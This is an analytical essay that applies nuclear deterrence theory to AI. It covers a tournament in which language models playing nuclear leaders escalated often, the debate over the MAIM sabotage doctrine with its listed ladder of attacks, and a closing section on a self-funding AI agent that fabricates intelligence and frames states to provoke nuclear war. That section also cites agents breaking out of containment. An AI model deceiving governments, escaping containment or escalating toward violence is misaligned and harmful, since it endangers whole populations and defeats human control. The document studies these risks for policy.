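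A crisis between nuclear powers can produce this situation without anyone planning it. Forces go on alert, people become nervous, and a false alarm or a misread move is more likely to start a war. To be deterred, the Soviet Union only has to believe that its pressure on Berlin raises the chance of a war that neither side wants, and that neither can fully remove that chance. It does not have to believe that an American president would coolly choose all-out war over the city.

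A threat to risk war can be more believable than a threat of certain war, but it cannot make up for caring less about the outcome than the opponent does. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in an all-out war, the United States would lose 10 if it lost Berlin, and the Soviet Union would gain 6 by taking it. Nobody would believe that the United States would accept a loss of 1,000 to avoid a loss of 10. But a confrontation with a 0.8 percent chance of war has an expected loss of only 8 for each side. The United States would rather face that than lose the city, provided it expects the Soviet Union to back down, and the Soviet Union would rather back down than risk a loss of 8 for a gain of 6. But if Berlin were worth 12 to the Soviet Union, the risk would have to exceed 1.2 percent to deter it, and the United States would accept no more than 1 percent.

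Schelling used this idea to reinterpret the American troops in Europe. People usually described them as a trip wire, meaning that an invasion would bring the United States into the war whether or not it wanted to fight. Such a wire either sets off all-out war or fails altogether. Schelling thought the troops were more like a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of all-out war rises as the invader moves from one to the next. Fighting a limited war therefore threatens the enemy with casualties and other direct losses, and it also raises the risk of all-out war for both sides.

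Threatening a risk of war has an advantage over threatening certain war if the threatener has misjudged the situation. The enemy may be unable to stop in time, for example, or to control an ally. A state that has promised certain war must then either start it or lose its credibility. A state that has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war can carry out the threat and still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war. The threat also keeps its force if the enemy defies it once and nothing happens, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

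The risk has to be real, though. A government cannot create it just by announcing that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. In Schelling's example, one of two people in a rowing boat says, "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other will not believe this, but will be more impressed if the first actually starts rocking the boat.

Rocking the boat is meant to make an opponent act, whereas deterrence is meant to keep the opponent from acting. Schelling pointed out that this difference affects how large the threat should be. A deterrent threat does no harm as long as the opponent holds back, so one that is larger than necessary may still serve its purpose. A threat meant to force a withdrawal often has to start before the opponent complies, and both sides run the risk in the meantime. If the risk of disaster is 1 percent a week, the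 total risk is about 10 percent after ten weeks and 41 percent after a year. Such a threat should therefore carry a small risk rather than a large one, and the opponent must be able to comply quickly.

Kahn wanted a deterrent that was controllable and unlikely to cause accidents. Schelling also wanted to keep the risk of accidental war low in general, but he thought a side losing a limited war might deliberately keep the risk of all-out war moderately above zero.

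### Would rational leaders carry out the threat?

In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the political scientist Frank Zagare argues that classical theory never properly explained why rational leaders would carry out threats of mutual destruction. He bases his criticism on Chicken, the game many classical theorists used to represent a nuclear standoff. The numbers run from 4 (best outcome) to 1 (worst), with State A's ranking first.

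| | State B cooperates | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| State A cooperates | Status quo (3, 3) | B wins (2, 4) |
| State A defects | A wins (4, 2) | Conflict (1, 1) |

Conflict is the worst outcome for both states, so a state that expects its rival to defect does better by giving way. Rational states can therefore reach conflict only by mistake. The status quo is also unstable, because a state that expects its rival to cooperate does better by defecting. Zagare concludes that classical theorists can explain the long peace of the Cold War only by treating leaders as rational when they yield to a threat and irrational when they make one.

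In his own theory, players have to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never reach. A challenger decides whether to make a demand, the defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then holds firm or backs down. We can analyze Kahn's Berlin crisis by working backward from the last choice. If the Soviet Union would rather fight than back down, and the United States would rather give up the city than fight, the United States will concede, so the Soviet Union can safely make its demand. If the United States would instead rather fight than concede, the same demand leads to war. The Soviet Union prefers the status quo to war, so it makes no demand. Kahn's Type II forces were meant to change American preferences in this way.

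But deterrence can also work when neither side is willing to fight. A challenger that knows it would back down has no reason to start. Zagare thinks classical writers paid too much attention to the defender's threat and too little to the challenger's resolve and how satisfied it was with the status quo. He cites a 2002 study by Vesna Danilovic of attempts to protect other states, which found that a defender's regional interests predicted the outcome far better than the kind of bargaining tactics Schelling recommended. This fits the Berlin example, where each side accepts more risk the more it cares about the city.

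Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) uses game theory to examine two ways of making nuclear threats believable. In the first, which is Schelling's, leaders never have to choose all-out war, only to accept some risk of it. Powell points out that this still relies on the same ultimate punishment as the 1950s doctrine of massive retaliation, an unlimited nuclear attack. The second is limited retaliation, which uses punishments small enough that a leader might really choose them. An enemy that has suffered a limited strike may hold back its reply to protect what it has left, but it has little reason to do so after an unlimited attack.

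The two methods overlap in practice. Schelling discussed destroying one Soviet city a day until Soviet troops left a country they had invaded. He recognized that even a single nuclear explosion on enemy territory might start an escalation to all-out war.

Neither method fully answers Zagare's objection. If leaders on both sides were rational at every step and could stop whenever they liked, a small clash could not turn into all-out war, and the threat that it might would be empty. The threat is credible only if leaders could really lose control, for example because an officer acts without orders or one side wrongly believes the other is about to strike. Well-protected forces and tight command make a direct attack less tempting, as Albert Wohlstetter wanted, but they also make such a loss of control less likely, which weakens the threat that Schelling thought could protect places like Berlin.

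### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

There have been too few nuclear crises to test these theories well. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, reported a tournament in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

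On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted these options from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, which arranges a conflict in steps of rising intensity, with recognizable thresholds between some of them. Kahn's ladder, from his 1965 book *On Escalation*, had 44 steps. Payne also added random accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

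The models escalated a great deal. At least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, and the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. The rates for each model were:

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
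| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures may overstate how often the models used the weapons. A *threat* of strategic attack ranks above tactical use on the scale, so a model that went straight to such a threat would count under "tactical use" without having fired anything. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and a random accident turned it into all-out war.

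Nuclear threats rarely worked in the tournament. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those at the tactical threshold. But these figures are a poor measure of deterrence as Brodie or Kahn understood it. Every game began with a crisis already under way, so the tournament could not count the challenges that a nuclear threat had prevented from the start. Zagare makes a similar complaint about much of the research on real states. The models were also reluctant to give ground in general. None of them ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so their failure to retreat after a threat may be weak evidence about threats in particular.

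OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since then, and these may behave differently. Even for the models Payne tested, the results are evidence about how they play a particular game, not about how governments behave. The models had no populations to lose and no cabinets or allies to restrain them, and some of their instructions said that an opportunity might not come again. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also thinks their reasoning probably draws on strategic writing in their training data. If so, a model's reasoning like Schelling or Kahn is weak evidence that either was right. A tournament like this is more useful for learning what advice a model might give in a crisis, and how much that advice depends on how someone describes the situation.

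Deadlines seemed to matter most. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was cautious. Its median peak escalation was a little above nuclear signaling, and it lost every game it played against another model. In games with a deadline, its median peak rose above strategic nuclear threats, and it won 75 percent of them. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two. Still, the pattern fits Albert Wohlstetter's point that deterrence depends partly on how risky it looks to hold back.

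## What AI strategists borrowed: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Writers on AI governance often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but few borrow from deterrence theory. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory. About ten discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for an international AI body, though most of these stress that the fit would be imperfect. The problem of verifying what a rival is doing with software comes up throughout the 43 works. Some treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium, because both are physical inputs that governments can control.

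Hatz describes only two of the 43 as using deterrence logic, and their recommendations are nearly opposite. Seth Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang want that infrastructure to stay vulnerable, so that no state dares to race for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

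Hatz's references include nothing by Brodie, Wohlstetter, Kahn, Schelling or Snyder. The works under review may still cite them, but much of the theory seems to reach AI strategy secondhand. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes its conditions for deterrence from modern works such as Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. Some borrowing is direct. Payne built his tournament on Kahn's ladder, and Sam Winter-Levy names Schelling in an interview with 80,000 Hours and calls second-strike capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence.

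The most familiar borrowed term is "mutual assured destruction" (MAD), which none of the five writers had in 1961. It means a condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. The Pentagon under Robert McNamara spoke of "assured destruction" in the mid-1960s. Historians usually credit the full phrase and its acronym to Donald Brennan, a critic of the idea who worked at Kahn's Hudson Institute, though some accounts date this to 1962 and others to about 1971. Most of Wohlstetter's article was about how hard this condition is to achieve, which is easy to forget when borrowing only the name.

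### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin with what a state would fear if a rival were close to superintelligence. If the rival kept control of it, the rival could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. If the rival lost control, the AI itself would threaten everyone. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so the state has a reason to stop the project without knowing which will happen.

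In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia. They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. This could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close.

A threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. It would start with espionage, which intelligence agencies do anyway, and then move on to cyberattacks and, if necessary, physical strikes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts the possible attacks in ascending order of severity:

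1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. sabotage that nobody can trace, such as paying criminals to cut fiber-optic cables
3. frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the continental United States

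A state that expects this response has less reason to race, which is how MAIM deters. The three authors offer MAIM both as a forecast of what states will do anyway and as a policy to make the situation safer. Delaney treats the two separately and doubts the forecast. Taking China as the saboteur, he gives a 70 percent chance that it would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent.

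To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on a ladder of sabotage, discuss which projects would provoke it, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. They also want inspections of data centers and ways to verify where chips are. They hope the arrangement will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. Delaney suggests to those who favor MAIM that data centers be built in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

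### Mostly denial, with cities that can be moved

MAIM relies mostly on what Snyder called denial, though its defenders do not use the term. Denial alone leaves the racing state little worse off than if it had never tried. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, holding back is worth 0, and the state loses 10 by trying, whether or not it wins. Suppose also that the project succeeds unless a rival sabotages it. On average, the state gains by racing unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 percent. If the state also lost another 40 when sabotage succeeded, a chance of about 64 percent would be enough to remove that gain.

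Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made much the same objection without the numbers. They argue that a state loses its program whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Repeated sabotage would slow it down, protecting its data centers would use up money it needs for research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might steer it toward safer ones. These benefits are real, but some come from obstruction, which Snyder would have counted separately from deterrence. Sabotage can also punish a state, since data centers serve the rest of its economy too. That would strengthen the deterrent but also make the attack look more like an act of war.

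In this scheme, data centers play the part that cities played in MAD. Each side leaves them exposed, which keeps it cautious. Keeping cities exposed took some persuasion. In 1967 McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up missile defenses, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited them. But those defenses would probably not have stopped a large attack, so neither side gave up much protection. Protecting a data center is more practical, and its owners already have commercial reasons to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping powerful models away from terrorists, which requires securing them against theft. It may be possible to guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, while leaving the power supply and cooling exposed. But Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity,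 and doing so would also make theft easier.

### Does the power to sabotage survive?

Wohlstetter asked whether a retaliatory force would still work after an attack. The corresponding question for MAIM is whether a state could still sabotage its rival after the rival had attacked first or pulled ahead.

The threat behind MAIM survives a rival's attack fairly well. If the United States wrecked China's data centers, China could still use its hackers and missiles to wreck American data centers. Neither side can disarm the other by sabotaging it first, which is close to what Schelling meant by stability. But if the tools of sabotage came to depend on AI running in the same data centers, the first attack would also disarm the victim, much as Wohlstetter feared a surprise attack would destroy bombers on the ground.

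Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works much less well if the rival pulls ahead. A missile submarine will deter as well next year as it does today, but the threat of sabotage lasts only until the rival's AI can block it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the RAND objection that a state that reaches superintelligence first can cancel the other's threat. A government unsure how close its rival is would have to worry about waiting too long to act. Brodie saw the same danger in a race to build bombs when one side was about to get ahead.

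Mazarr concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the description. They call MAIM preemption, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, and think it unhelpful to judge it by whether it has a secure second strike. That is a fair defense of the policy, but it means MAD's record is not evidence for MAIM. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, so the comparison offers little evidence about attacks on a state that does.

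### Five hurdles for a saboteur

Sabotage faces hurdles similar to those Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. A state has to detect the project, judge it dangerous in time, decide to act, reach the project, and disable it for long enough to matter. In the example above, where denial alone had to work 90 percent of the time, each of these five steps would have to succeed about 98 percent of the time. A saboteur can improve its odds by trying more than once, but the victim learns from each attempt what to protect.

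**Detecting the project.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. The RAND authors doubted that intelligence would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. They also note that the largest data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily. But it is harder to tell from outside what a data center is doing than to find it, because the same chips can be used to serve customers or design the next model.

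**Judging the danger in time.** Nuclear deterrence had an obvious line because a nuclear strike either happens or does not. Delaney argues that AI has no such line, and that a state could expand its computing power gradually without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

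Their other answer is that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. A vague red line also differs from Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance," in which war might come even if neither government chose it. With a vague red line, the threatening state still chooses whether to attack, so its rival can doubt that it would.

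Companies would also approach a recursion gradually, by handing more and more of their research to AI. By the time a rival was sure that no humans were involved, much of the advantage might already exist. An earlier red line would leave more time, but it would also cover more ordinary research, so states would be less likely to accept it.

**Deciding to act.** The most serious objection in the RAND critique is that MAIM could make war more likely. If each side is watching for a moment that nobody can define, and is ready to attack when it comes, the result would be what the critique calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself causes this danger, and that an agreed escalation ladder would give states options short of war. The strength of this reply depends on what states would do without MAIM. If they would sabotage each other anyway, rules for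 doing so are an improvement. Mazarr sees little sign so far that Washington or Beijing is thinking this way, and if he is right, adopting the doctrine could create some of the danger it is meant to manage.

MAIM also has to do more than deter, because AI development is already under way and a state may have to make its rival stop. Schelling thought this called for small risks that start before the rival complies. Low-level sabotage fits this description quite well. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use early attacks to signal that a rival has crossed a line.

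But they also say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, and these two claims are hard to reconcile. Sabotage can work as denial even when it is anonymous, because a ruined training run sets a project back whoever ruined it. But a warning works only if the victim knows who sent it and what would make the attacks stop. Otherwise the victim might blame a software fault or the wrong country.

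According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a saboteur would not need to hit that many to disrupt an AI project. They argue that many AI companies have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their argument seems right for a project that depends on a few large sites and on new chips, but weaker for one that has already stockpiled what it needs.

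**Disabling it for long enough.** Delaney, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, warns that AI development might continue in hardened underground data centers or be spread over many sites. He also gives the counterargument that computing power is now very concentrated and that moving it would take a lot of time and money. Hendrycks and Khoja had made a similar point and added that a rival that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions.

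That inference is shaky, because a state might harden its data centers because it wants to race or because its rival has announced a policy of sabotaging them. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM would have the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure while formally promising not to attack China's. Like Wohlstetter's approach to deterrence, it tries to make a first strike pointless. Mazarr's proposal also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for neither side to gain absolute control. If a recursion can produce a decisive lead in months, hardened data centers would make it harder for the trailing state to stop the leader.

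Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays the project by at least six months. Whether that is long enough depends on what the saboteur does in the meantime. In an earlier critique, Peter Wildeford and Delaney put China and the United States only months apart, so a six-month delay could put the saboteur ahead. The victim would then have the same reason to sabotage the new leader. The cycle would end only if both sides accepted limits, so inspections matter more to MAIM than its name suggests.

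### An AI as the third party

Another risk of anonymous attacks is that a third party may be behind them. A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear states that a third party deliberately sets off. Schelling noted the problem in 1960. Strategists usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power or an ally, and later writers added terrorist groups. Panda (2026) argues in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that it could now be an AI agent that pays for its own computing and runs without human involvement.

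Such an agent would not need access to nuclear weapons or any wish to start a war. In one of Panda's scenarios, it poses online as an independent analyst and builds an excellent track record analysing one country's missiles. During a crisis, it publishes fake evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base, and the rival's intelligence agencies believe it. In another scenario, two nuclear states are competing to regulate computing power that the agent relies on, so it stages a cyberattack on one and frames the other.

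In Schelling's model of mutual fear, the agent might have to do little to make a government prefer striking first. When a successful surprise attack is worth nearly as much as peace, fake evidence that raised the government's estimate of the chance of an irrational attack from 5 to 15 percent could be enough.

Panda offers these scenarios as a problem that deserves theoretical attention. The evidence behind them is that AI agents broke out of containment during evaluations in the summer of 2026, which falls far short of an agent supporting itself and manipulating governments. MAIM would make the scenario worse. If states expected covert sabotage from each other, they would see a third party's attack as the next step on the escalation ladder. Panda adds that even a government that discovered the agent might suspect its adversary of controlling it.

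### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China took a small step toward addressing such misunderstandings in September 2026. As Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. It also said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese statement, which ChinaTechNews (2026) quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

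Schelling gave a good reason for wanting a secure line between rival governments. If an enemy might attack out of fear, making that enemy feel safer can be in your own interest, as with the business partner who buys the other a padlock. A government that had lost a training run could use the line to ask its rival about it before retaliating. The line would also make it harder for a third party to forge messages between them.

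A phone line gives less protection than a padlock, however, because a government that had carried out the sabotage could use the line to deny it, and the denial would sound the same as an honest one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, argue for regular contact before anything goes wrong, which might at least help each side judge what the other says. Inspections of data centers would come closer to what Schelling had in mind, because they would let a frightened government check for itself.
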